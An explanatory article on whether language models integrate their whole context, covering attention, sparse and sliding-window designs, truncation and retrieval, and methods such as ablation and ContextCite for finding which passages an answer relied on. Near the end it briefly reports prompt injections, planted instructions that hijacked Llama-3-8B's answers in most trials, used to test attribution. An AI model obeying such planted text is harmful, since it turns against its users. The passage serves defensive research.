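# Whether language models integrate all of their context or rely on parts of it when answering

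## What does a language model do with its context when it answers?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece is given the text so far, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The text so far is the model's *context*, which can include instructions from the company that runs the model, documents a user has attached, the conversation, and whatever part of the answer the model has already written. Models also retain a lot of knowledge from training, called *parametric knowledge*, and can use it to answer without using the documents.

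People who give a model a case file or a year of correspondence tend to assume that its answer takes all of the text into account, which can mean several things. In one sense it is true of most models by construction, but in others it is often false. Telling these senses apart takes some knowledge of how a model gets from its context to an answer.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rare one. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 1.33 tokens per English word. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. The paper lists windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol, which is enough to hold both *War and Peace* and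 *Great Expectations*.

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A *forward pass* is one run of the network, from the context to probabilities for the next token. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 model), and adds information about the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. The 2017 model had six layers on its output side, and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small recent model, has 28. In each layer, an attention step lets every position take in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program chooses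 a token, appends it to the context and starts another forward pass.

In a standard transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, because the feed-forward step processes each position separately. A sentence on page 9 of a document can therefore affect the answer only through attention, either directly or by way of intermediate positions.

### Attention, worked through for three tokens

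For each position, the attention step multiplies the vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query of one position and the key of another give a score: their dot product, divided by the square root of the key's length *d*. (Without the division, long vectors would produce very large scores.) A function with the name softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. For all positions together, Vaswani and colleagues write

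Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where softmax gives a position with score sᵢ the weight

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Each layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices. Each copy is an *attention head*, and the 2017 model had eight per layer. One head may put most of its weight on the previous word, while another puts it on an earlier mention of the same name.

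Language models add a *causal mask*, which sets each position's scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, the softmax gives those later positions zero weight, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

In a made-up example with the three tokens "Tenants", "give" and "notice", each key has length 4 and the query at "notice" is (2, 2, 0, 0). Each score is the dot product of the query and a key, divided by 2, the square root of the key length.

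| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| give | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| notice | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The exponentials add up to 23.80, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output at "notice" is (0.886, 0.156), mostly the value of "Tenants" with a little of the other two. At "give", the mask removes "notice". If the two remaining tokens had scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.881 and 0.119, and the weight of "notice" would be exactly 0.

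The exponential of a finite score is always above zero, so every token that the mask permits gets some weight. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) show in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, each of the *n* weights lies between exp(−δ)/n and exp(δ)/n. They ran about 4,000 tokens of computer code through Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and found an average δ of 5.69 across its heads. For a head with that δ, each weight lies between roughly 0.0000008 and 0.074. So in one sense a transformer uses its entire context every time, unless it uses sparse attention, which skips some positions by design.

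This is a weak sense, because a token can receive attention and still have almost no effect. If the score of "notice" in the table changed from 0 to −10, its weight would drop to about 0.000002, and deleting the token would change the head's output by a few parts in a million. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured something similar in a 0.6-billion-parameter model they had trained to name the one document in its context that answers a query. With 500 documents, the right document's contribution was 0.91 times the size of one late layer's whole attention output, and the model named it for 95.8% of queries. With 10,000 documents, the contribution was 0.01 times that size and the success rate was 0.2%, an example of how attention is diluted in long inputs.

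A small attention weight in one head also does not prove that the model did not use a token, since another head may have attended to it, or an intermediate position may have taken in its content several layers earlier and passed it on.

The causal mask also means that the vectors for page 9 are the same whatever page 97 contains and whatever question comes at the end. In *Trace as State*, Zou and Tang (2026) calculated how much extra memory this can require of a processor that reads its input once. Suppose a task starts in one of eight states, and a long list of instructions changes the state. A processor that is given the starting state first needs to store only the current state, which takes 3 bits. If the starting state comes last, the processor may have to store where each of the eight would have led. There are 8⁸ possible combinations, so this takes 24 bits. In general, *b* bits become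 *b* · 2ᵇ. This is a worst case, and a transformer keeps vectors for all earlier tokens rather than one small memory, so Zou and Tang treat the result as a reason to run experiments, not as a description of real models.

### Reasoning text

Many current models write *reasoning text* before they answer. Each token of this text joins the context, so later positions can attend to it. A model can therefore copy facts from page 9 and page 97 into adjacent sentences, draw an intermediate conclusion, and continue from there. This spreads the work over hundreds of forward passes, where otherwise it would all have to happen in one.

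Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, tested this by scattering up to twenty short records through unrelated text and asking models to count them. When models had to answer immediately, median accuracy across twelve model groups on passages of only 1,000 tokens was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Writing out reasoning first raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

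Shan and colleagues found that two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, count the records in a passage differently depending on whether they write reasoning text. Without it, the attention heads that pick out records spread their attention over most of them at once, and the internal states for neighbouring counts overlapped. With it, the models listed the records, and just before each item certain heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. The models then took the count from the list. When the researchers blanked out the internal vectors for the original records but left the list in place, accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Blanking out the list instead cut accuracy to 1% and 15%.

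Results on counting alone cannot show whether larger models behave the same way on less artificial tasks. If they do, a fact that the reasoning text omits may well not inform the answer, even though it is still in the context. An omission becomes more likely as the number of steps grows. If each lookup fails independently with probability γ, a list of N items is complete with probability (1 − γ)ᴺ. With a 1% failure rate and 20 items, the chance of a complete list is 82%.

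Restating evidence also helps in other settings. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed school mathematics problems within 26,250 tokens of unrelated essays. Mistral-7B, an older open model, solved 35.5% of the problems when it answered directly and 66.7% when it first recited the relevant facts and then worked from them in a new, short prompt. Some of that gain presumably comes from removing the essays.

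Zou and Tang collected a model's reasoning from five attempts at a problem and supplied it on a new attempt, either before or after the long document. On a task that required finding predecessors in a graph from a long list of edges, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview got 29.2% of answers exactly right at first, 43.0% with its earlier reasoning after the list, and 81.8% with the same reasoning before it. The gap between the last two figures is consistent with the causal mask, which allows the reasoning to affect how the model encodes the list only if the reasoning comes first.

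### Four questions about one lease

Suppose a user gives a model a 120-page file about a shop lease. Clause 14, on page 9, reads, "The tenant may end this lease by giving ninety days' notice." An amendment on page 97, which both parties signed two years later, reads, "The period in clause 14 becomes thirty days." The other pages deal with parking, insurance and signs. The user asks how much notice the tenant must give, and the model answers ninety days.

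Did it use the file? There are four things one might be asking.

- What did the model have access to? All 120 pages, which come to perhaps 80,000 tokens and fit in any of the windows above.
- What received attention? Every page, to some degree.
- What did the answer rely on? An answer *relies* on a passage if changing or removing the passage would change the answer. One finds out by editing the file and asking again.
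- What ought it to have relied on? This depends on the law of contract and the meaning of the question, and no measurement of the model can settle it.

Here is how the parts of the file might come out, on the assumption that clause 14 drew most of the attention.

| Part of the file | Access | Attention | Answer relies on it | Answer ought to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 14 | Yes | Strong | Yes | Yes, but not for the number |
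| Amendment | Yes | Weak | No | Yes |
| Parking, insurance, signs | Yes | Weak | No | No |

The amendment and the parking pages differ only in the last column. The model is right to ignore the parking pages, but ignoring the amendment is *partial conditioning*, which means answering as if it had received only some of the relevant context. We therefore learn little about whether a model used its context well from finding that it relied on 2% of its input, unless we also know which passages were relevant.

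Lawyers' questions often need only a small part of the file. In *Inject or Navigate?*, Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026) tested this at Syntheia, a company that indexes contracts. They compared a model that received six whole agreements, about 163,000 tokens per question, with one that received only the sections a search had picked out, about 9,400 tokens. On 18 questions that the agreements could answer, an AI judge with reference answers rated the two equal 16 times and preferred the full text twice. Both times, the question involved provisions that draw on several cross-referenced clauses.

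Cross-references are also hard for attention to follow. The amendment in the lease, for example, never mentions tenants or notice. *HeadMem* (2026) analyzed the attention heads that retrieve material for a question and found that they matched the question's own tokens and missed evidence that shared none of them. The test used chains of five statements, each leading to the next. A memory that kept only the tokens those heads selected never held a complete chain, and a Llama model using it scored 35.8 at 128,000 tokens. With all five statements forced into the memory, the model scored 98.8, which shows that it could combine the statements once it had them.

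A language model can retrieve information from its context and still fail to use it properly. Du and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat test problems word for word from inputs of 30,000 tokens, and it succeeded on 970 of 1,000. But its accuracy in solving the same problems was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

A model can also rely on outdated information in its context when it answers. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight open models on dialogues in which a user revises a request. A simple classifier could still read the old value from the model's internal vectors at the place where the user had first stated it, with 87% to 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They then blocked the model's access to that first statement. Support for the old value over its rival fell by 14.66 units of log-probability when the value was still current, and by 6.31 when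 the user had already replaced it. Some fall is inevitable in either case, because hiding the only mention of a value makes it less likely. The smaller fall after the update shows that the update weakened the old statement's influence, though much of that influence seems to have survived. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two Qwen models by replacing an unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact in question. Both models did worse, and every answer that went from right to wrong gave the outdated value.

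### Three tests of integration

A model *integrates* its context if it combines all the relevant passages so that each affects the answer as much as it should. In practice, this means passing three tests.

1. Every relevant passage can change the answer.
2. Each changes it by the right amount.
3. Changes of order that carry no information leave it alone.

In the lease example, we can check whether each passage matters by editing it. If the amendment said sixty days, the answer should become sixty. If clause 14 concerned repairs instead of notice, the amendment would no longer be relevant to the question. But changing "ninety" to "forty-five" in clause 14 should make no difference, because the amendment has replaced that number.

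Requiring each passage to affect the answer by the right amount is stricter than requiring it to have some effect. A model that read "ninety days" in one passage and "thirty days" in another and answered "sixty days" would be using both passages and would still be wrong. When evidence is a matter of degree, probability theory determines the right amount. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, one report favours it by 4 to 1, and an independent report favours it by 3 to 1. The odds should then be 12 to 1. (On the scale of *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, independent pieces of evidence add.) A model that answers 4 to 1 has ignored the second report, and one that answers 6 to 1 has used both but given them too little weight. If the second report merely copies the first, 4 to 1 is correct.

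The requirement that order not matter goes back at least to Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023). In *Lost in the Middle*, they moved the one useful document to different places among irrelevant ones. Because rearranging the documents does not change the desired answer, they argued that a model that uses its context robustly should perform about equally well wherever the useful document appears. This property is called *order invariance*. A model can easily have it without using its context well. For example, a model that always ignores the amendment will answer "ninety" wherever the amendment appears.

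The order of the text in a context sometimes carries information, and then the answer should depend on it. The amendment prevails over clause 14 because the parties signed it later. If both documents are dated, the answer should still be thirty when the amendment is printed first. In a chat, a user who writes "book it for Friday" and then "make it Saturday" usually doesn't date the messages, so only their order shows which instruction stands, and swapping them should change the answer from Saturday to Friday.

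## Which systems leave out part of the context by design?

In the lease example, the model received all 120 pages and gave each at least a little attention. Many current systems process less of their input than that. Some models have layers in which a token can attend to only a small part of the earlier text, and the software that runs a model often sends it only part of what the user supplied.

Systems leave out part of the context mainly to reduce cost. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all earlier ones, so a token late in a long context takes more computation to generate than an early one. Belcak and colleagues measured the cost of serving three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Increasing the window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied the cost of each generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

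### Sliding windows and recurrent layers

In a layer with *sliding-window attention*, each token attends only to the most recent tokens. Some layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, have a window of 1,024 tokens. At the end of a 256,000-token context, that window covers 0.4% of the text.

Several such layers together reach further than one. With a window of 128 tokens, counting the token itself, the token at position 1,000 attends to positions 873 to 1,000 in the first layer. In the second layer it attends to the same positions, but the vector at position 873 now contains information from as far back as position 746. Each further layer adds 127 positions, so 61 layers reach back about 7,700 tokens. That is less than 1% of a million-token context, and information from the farthest of those tokens has to pass through dozens of intermediate vectors.

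Developers therefore tend to combine sliding windows with layers of another kind. Step 3.7 Flash has three sliding-window layers, each with a window of 512 tokens, for every full-attention layer. Qwen 3.6 27B has the same three-to-one ratio but uses *recurrent* layers instead of sliding windows. A recurrent layer updates a stored state with every token and never goes back to earlier tokens. The state is the same size after 200,000 tokens as after 200, so it cannot preserve every detail. In a *hybrid* model like this, the exact wording of page 9 presumably has to come through the full-attention layers.

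### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

*Sparse attention* is any attention that skips some earlier tokens. A sliding window skips tokens beyond a set distance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version, developed by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, that chooses which tokens to keep by their content. For each new token, a layer does three things.

1. A small, cheap network, the *indexer*, scores every earlier token.
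2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. Ordinary attention runs over those 2,048 tokens and ignores the rest.

The indexer's score for earlier token *s*, seen from token *t*, is

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · max(0, qₜⱼ · kₛ)

where *j* runs over the indexer's heads, *q* and *k* are small queries and keys of its own, and *w* is a weight that depends on token *t*. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate full attention. The target was the attention each token received, added up over all heads, and the training pushed the indexer's scores towards the same distribution. Then DeepSeek switched on the selection and trained the whole model with it for another 944 billion tokens.

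In the earlier three-token example, an indexer that kept only the top two tokens would cut the weight of "notice" from 0.042 to exactly zero. The indexer scores every earlier token, but those it drops receive no attention and contribute nothing to that layer's output.

In a full context of 128,000 tokens, each token can directly read 2,048 others in one layer, or 1.6% of the text. Over several layers it can read more, partly because each layer makes its own selection, as *IndexCache* (2026) explains. But *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets, which limits this gain. A token can also get information indirectly, because each of the 2,048 tokens it selects may have read 2,048 others in the layer below. That allows about 4.2 million indirect reads (2,048 × 2,048), far more than the number of tokens in the window, so in principle two layers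 are enough to reach the whole context.

In practice, however, the model makes its selections for tokens in the middle of a document before it reaches the question, so those tokens may lack information needed to answer it. For tokens after the question, the model can search for that information, and it makes a new selection in every layer for each token it generates. A model that writes reasoning text therefore has many more chances to find the amendment on page 97 than one that answers at once.

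The loss of accuracy appears to be small. DeepSeek compared an experimental version of V3.2 with V3.1-Terminus, the full-attention model it started from, and found no substantial drop on short or long tasks. On AA-LCR, an independent test with 100 questions about sets of long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher, a difference of about four questions. It had also received extra training, so the comparison does not rule out that the selection itself reduces accuracy. Z.ai's GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2 have adopted the same mechanism.

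### DeepSeek's V4 series and other open models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with million-token windows, in which two kinds of layer alternate through most of the network. Both kinds merge neighbouring tokens into shared entries before attention. One kind makes an entry for every four tokens, and an indexer selects which entries each new token attends to, 1,024 in the Pro model and 512 in the smaller Flash model. The other kind makes an entry for every 128 tokens, and each new token attends to all of them. Both kinds also attend to the last 128 tokens unmerged.

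At a million tokens, the Pro model's selective layers use about 0.4% of the 250,000 entries available to them. Each entry also draws on the preceding four tokens, so the share of tokens involved can be up to 0.8%. The other layers cover the whole context with about 7,800 entries, but each entry compresses 128 tokens, or about 96 English words, into 512 numbers. Whether a detail such as "thirty days" can be recovered from such an entry depends on weights that the model computed before it processed the question.

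Here is how several open-weight models compare. The percentages are shares of a full window.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Layers with restricted reading | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 256,000 | Last 1,024 tokens (0.4%) | Everything |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 256,000 | Last 512 tokens (0.2%) | Everything |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 256,000 | Fixed-size state | Everything |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 2,048 selected tokens (1.6%) | None |
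| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 million | 1,024 selected entries (0.4%) | Everything, merged 128 tokens at a time |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 200,000 | None | Everything |

DeepSeek found that V4's ability to retrieve passages stayed steady up to 128,000 tokens and then visibly declined. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5 on the retrieval test MRCR, between Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. These models differ in many ways besides attention, so we can't infer from the ranking how much the merging hurts retrieval.

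### What the software removes

The surrounding software can drop text before the model runs, in which case the model can't recover it. The crudest method is truncation, which cuts off whatever doesn't fit. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence in long passages and tested whether three sizes of Qwen3 could find it. When a passage exceeded the models' window of 128,000 tokens, they received only its beginning. All three found the sentence 41.7% of the time in passages of 256,000 tokens and 3.3% of the time at a million. The three models had identical scores at every length because the result depended only on whether the sentence fell before the cut.

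Retrieval is more selective. A typical system divides documents into chunks, searches them for text that resembles the user's question, and puts the best matches into the context. The contract search that Hany and colleagues tested worked this way. The search can miss relevant text. In the lease, a keyword search for "tenant" and "notice" would return clause 14 but not the amendment, which contains neither word.

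In long conversations, software can replace old material with a summary or delete it. DeepSeek tried both on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, because more than 20% of the cases exceeded the context window of its V3.2 model. The model scored 51.4 without either measure. Summarising the history each time the window was 80% full raised the score to 60.2, and deleting all earlier searches and their results raised it to 67.6. Clearing the context let the model continue when it would otherwise have run out of space and stopped, so the higher scores don't show that the history was useless.

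In ordinary chat, both V3.2 and V4 also lose their earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, although the software keeps it when V4 is working with tools. Suppose the model listed every clause about notice in its reasoning but mentioned only one in its answer. If the user then asks about the others, the model has to find them again.

### Direct and selective reading compared

The effect of seeing only part of a text depends on how well the model can choose that part. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol long inputs in two ways. For direct reading, they put the text into the context. For selective reading, they stored it in files, which the model could search with ordinary commands and read a few thousand characters at a time. If the context approached a set limit, the model summarized its progress and continued from the summary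 in a new context. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the average scores were as follows.

| Test | Opus, direct | Opus, selective | GPT, direct | GPT, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Counting-Stars | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

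LongBench v2, LOONG and AA-LCR mostly use realistic documents, and many of their questions require evidence from several places. The other tests mostly scatter short facts through unrelated text.

Selective reading clearly works, but its advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. RULER used inputs of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, which exceed Opus's 200,000-token window. BABILong has 550 questions, with texts at five lengths from 64,000 to a million tokens. If the lengths were evenly represented, the full texts would total more than 200 million tokens, yet direct reading used only 72 million with Opus and 69 million with GPT. Neither model seems to have received the longest texts in full, and if so, the table partly compares searching a complete text with reading a truncated one.

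AA-LCR avoids that problem because its inputs average about 100,000 tokens, but the models also wrote more when they read selectively. Both wrote fewer than 500 tokens per question in direct reading and about 3,000, spread over several steps, in selective reading. Writing out intermediate work helps models even when they already have all the evidence, so some of Opus's 19-point gain may come from the extra writing rather than from reading less.

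The same researchers also tested summaries on tasks that involve many actions, such as fixing software. The model worked until its context reached a threshold, wrote a handover note, and started again with only the task and the note. Across six tests and several thresholds, score changes ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus and from −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT. Both models did worse at every threshold on only one test, FRAMES. The losses were small, at 1.3 to 3.7 points, but FRAMES depends most on combining evidence, because its questions require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Weaker models can lose far more. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on a set of programming tasks under the tightest limit, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to work between summaries.

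Belcak and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps only summaries is bound to do worse on some tasks. If it tosses a coin many times and later needs the outcome of one particular toss, a short summary cannot contain every outcome. They therefore keep the full record outside the context, where the model can search it, but the model then has to search for the right thing.

### Training a model to manage its own context

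Liu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3, which they named StateLM, to remove text from their own context. StateLM searches a document, reads a chunk, writes a note, and then deletes the chunk from its context, repeating this until its notes seem sufficient to answer. The researchers first trained the models on examples from Claude Opus 4.1, then trained some versions further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong or unfinished ones.

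With a context of 32,000 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter StateLM scored 84.2% on questions about novels, compared with 77.9% for the original Qwen3 with 128,000 tokens. On questions about long chat histories, StateLM scored 64.4% and Qwen3 54.1%. The gap was widest on BrowseComp-Plus, a research task with inputs averaging 552,000 tokens, where both models had 128,000 tokens of context and StateLM scored 51.3% to Qwen3's 5.5%. Truncation must account for some of these gaps, most obviously on BrowseComp-Plus. The chat histories are a fairer comparison because they average 115,000 tokens and Qwen3 could take in up to 120,000.

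The tools alone were not enough for small models. Given the same tools and detailed instructions, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model answered at most 30% of the document questions correctly, often because its context overflowed. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters scored 80.7% on the novels without the special training. StateLM itself sometimes missed evidence when a passage expressed the relevant fact in different words from the search. An agent reading the lease could get around this if it came up with the strategy of finding clause 14 first and then searching for other mentions of "clause 14".

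### What an advertised window means

The companies behind the leading closed models publish window sizes and prices but generally not the design of their attention layers, so users usually cannot find out whether some layers skip or merge tokens. Belcak and colleagues describe the layers of five open-weight models but give only windows and prices for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Some information about software is public. For example, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 covers a tool that starts a new context, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* likens to its own deletion of old searches.

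An advertised window is the most a model can take in at once. If a user's documents exceed it, the system must have left something out, shortened it, or read it in stages. If they fit, that doesn't guarantee that each token can attend directly to all of the text, or that the application sent all of it. The 80,000-token lease fits easily into V3.2's window, yet one token can attend directly to at most 2.6% of it in one layer. An application may also send only a few excerpts of a file that would fit. A developer who calls the model directly can control what goes in, but someone who uploads a file to a chat application often can't see what reached the model.

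## How can one tell which parts of the context an answer depended on?

Suppose the model received all 120 pages of the lease and correctly answered "thirty days". This doesn't show that it used the amendment on page 97, because thirty days may be a common notice period in its training data. To find out which text it used, one can ask the model, read its attention weights, train a probe on its activations, remove text and see what changes, or copy activations from one run into another. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest evidence.

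### Asking, attention weights and probes

If a user asks which clause an answer came from, the model writes more text, which may not describe how it produced the answer. It may name a clause that supports the answer but played no part in producing it. Researchers distinguish *corroborative* attribution, which looks for passages that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which looks for passages that caused the model to write it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that the two can give completely different results. When a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no passage supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) add in *AttriBoT* that even models trained to cite their sources only indicate how a source might support a statement. A model's own account of which passages it used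 is best treated as a guess to check by other means.

Attention weights come from the computation that produced the answer, but a high weight on a token doesn't always mean the answer depended on it. A head's weights have to add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. In most trained transformers, the surplus goes to the first token, called an *attention sink*, which is often a marker with no meaning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement in which a 15-billion-parameter model put 46.7% of its attention on the first token on average, and 83% in one layer.

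*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the sink usually adds little to a head's output because its value vector is short. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.83 on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.05, and 0.10 on "thirty", whose value vector has length 1. Their contributions have lengths of about 0.04 and 0.10, so "thirty" contributes more than twice as much with about an eighth of the weight. The causal mask also prevents the first token from attending to later tokens, so its vector is the same whatever document follows, and attention to it brings in none of the document's content.

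The network still depends on sinks. Deleting the first few tokens from a model's memory can make its output collapse, presumably because the surplus attention then lands on tokens with real content. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes that researchers have described sinks as a way for a head to do nothing, but it also cites a recent argument that they encode global information and affect the output. Not all models develop sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found none in models that scale each head's output with a learned gate, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

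Attention sinks are one reason why a high attention weight doesn't show that the answer depended on that part of the context. Average attention is also more reliable for some models than for others. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues found that ranking sentences by the attention they received worked almost as well as their own method for Llama-3-8B, but poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) also cites earlier work in which researchers could often change attention weights a lot without changing the output much.

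A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. To build one for the lease, a researcher could write a thousand leases, half with a notice period of thirty days and half with ninety, run the model on each, and save its activations at a chosen layer and position. The researcher would then train a simple classifier on those activations to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new leases, the activations at that layer and position contain information about the notice period.

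Even a perfectly accurate classifier may have learned something that merely correlates with the period, such as the style of the leases that have it, so researchers also train classifiers on the text alone for comparison. The classifier may also detect information that the model holds but doesn't use. For instance, Dokme and Heck's classifier could still read a value that the user had already replaced.

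### Removing text and patching activations

*Ablation* tests reliance directly, by removing part of the context to see how the answer changes. The simplest version is *leave-one-out*, which gives passage *i* the score

score(i) = log p(answer | question, context) − log p(answer | question, context without i).

The answer here is the one the model originally gave. If "thirty days" has a probability of 0.90 with the full lease and 0.09 without the amendment, the amendment scores log(0.90/0.09), or about 2.3. Probabilities reveal effects too small to change the wording of the answer. Some of these effects may concern only wording, though, so it is also worth having the model answer again without the amendment and checking whether the content changes.

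Ablation can show that the amendment mattered without showing how its content reached the answer. *Activation patching* can help show how, and for the lease it would work as follows.

1. Prepare two versions of the file that differ only in the amendment, where one has "thirty" and the other "sixty".
2. Run the model on both and save its activations.
3. Run the "thirty" version again, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the vector from the "sixty" run.
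4. See whether the answer moves from thirty towards sixty.

If it does, that vector carries information about the period and can change the answer. Repeating the test at other layers and positions traces how that information gets from page 97 to the answer. Because the two files differ by one word, patching avoids much of the disruption that deleting text can cause.

Activation patching requires access to the model's internals. If patching has no effect, the information may still have reached the answer by another route. A positive result applies only to the two files in the test. Patching may also create a mixture of activations that no ordinary text would produce. Someone who only wants to know whether the answer depends on the amendment can edit the amendment and ask again.

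### How ContextCite works

Leave-one-out takes one run for each passage, plus one for the full context. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues developed, usually needs far fewer runs because it removes many passages at once.

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make random versions of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, compute the probability of the model's original answer and convert it to log-odds.
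4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present.
5. Check the predictions on random versions that played no part in the fitting.

The linear model has the form

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. The number of versions required grows roughly as *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of sentences and *k* the number that matter.

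In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 random versions of the text were enough. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The measured log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

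The check in step 5 yields the *linear datamodeling score*, the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 is perfect. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues ran their tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about one Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that require several documents) and CNN/DailyMail (news articles to summarise). With 32 versions of the context, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) repeated the measurement with other models.

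| Model | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The scores are lowest on HotpotQA for all three models. This may be because sentences that are useful only in combination are harder to describe with separate weights. Trinh and colleagues point out that the measure favours ContextCite because it fits the same kind of data that the measure tests.

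Prompt injections, instructions planted in a document to take over the model's answer, provide a more independent check because the researcher knows the cause in advance. One type of attack worked on Llama-3-8B in 91 of 100 trials, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of the 91. With 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, ContextCite ranked the planted text first 90% of the time. In another experiment, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York. The researchers had planted a string of characters to cause a refusal, but ContextCite correctly identified a different cause, a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted string.

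### Cheaper methods

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. Leave-one-out can take far more, since a lease with 3,000 sentences requires 3,001 runs. Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT, which approximates the leave-one-out scores with three shortcuts.

- Reuse earlier work. Removing a sentence leaves the vectors for all earlier text unchanged, because of the causal mask. Storing them saves about half the arithmetic, and the method ran 1.6 times as fast in practice.
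- Start with large pieces. The effect of removing a whole paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences one by one. In the lease, one could remove each of the 120 pages in turn, keep the three that matter most, and then test their 75 or so sentences, for a total of about 200 runs.
- Use a smaller model. The scores of Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model whose answers they were scoring.

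Together, these shortcuts made the method more than 300 times as fast, so attribution took a thirtieth of the time needed to write the response. However, a small model can correlate highly with a large one on average and still react to different passages in a particular case. It seems most likely to miss passages that are hard to understand. AttriBoT can also use the small model only to narrow down the candidates, and then test those on the large model.

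AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, returns to attention weights but learns which heads to trust. It gives passage *s* the score

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(s)

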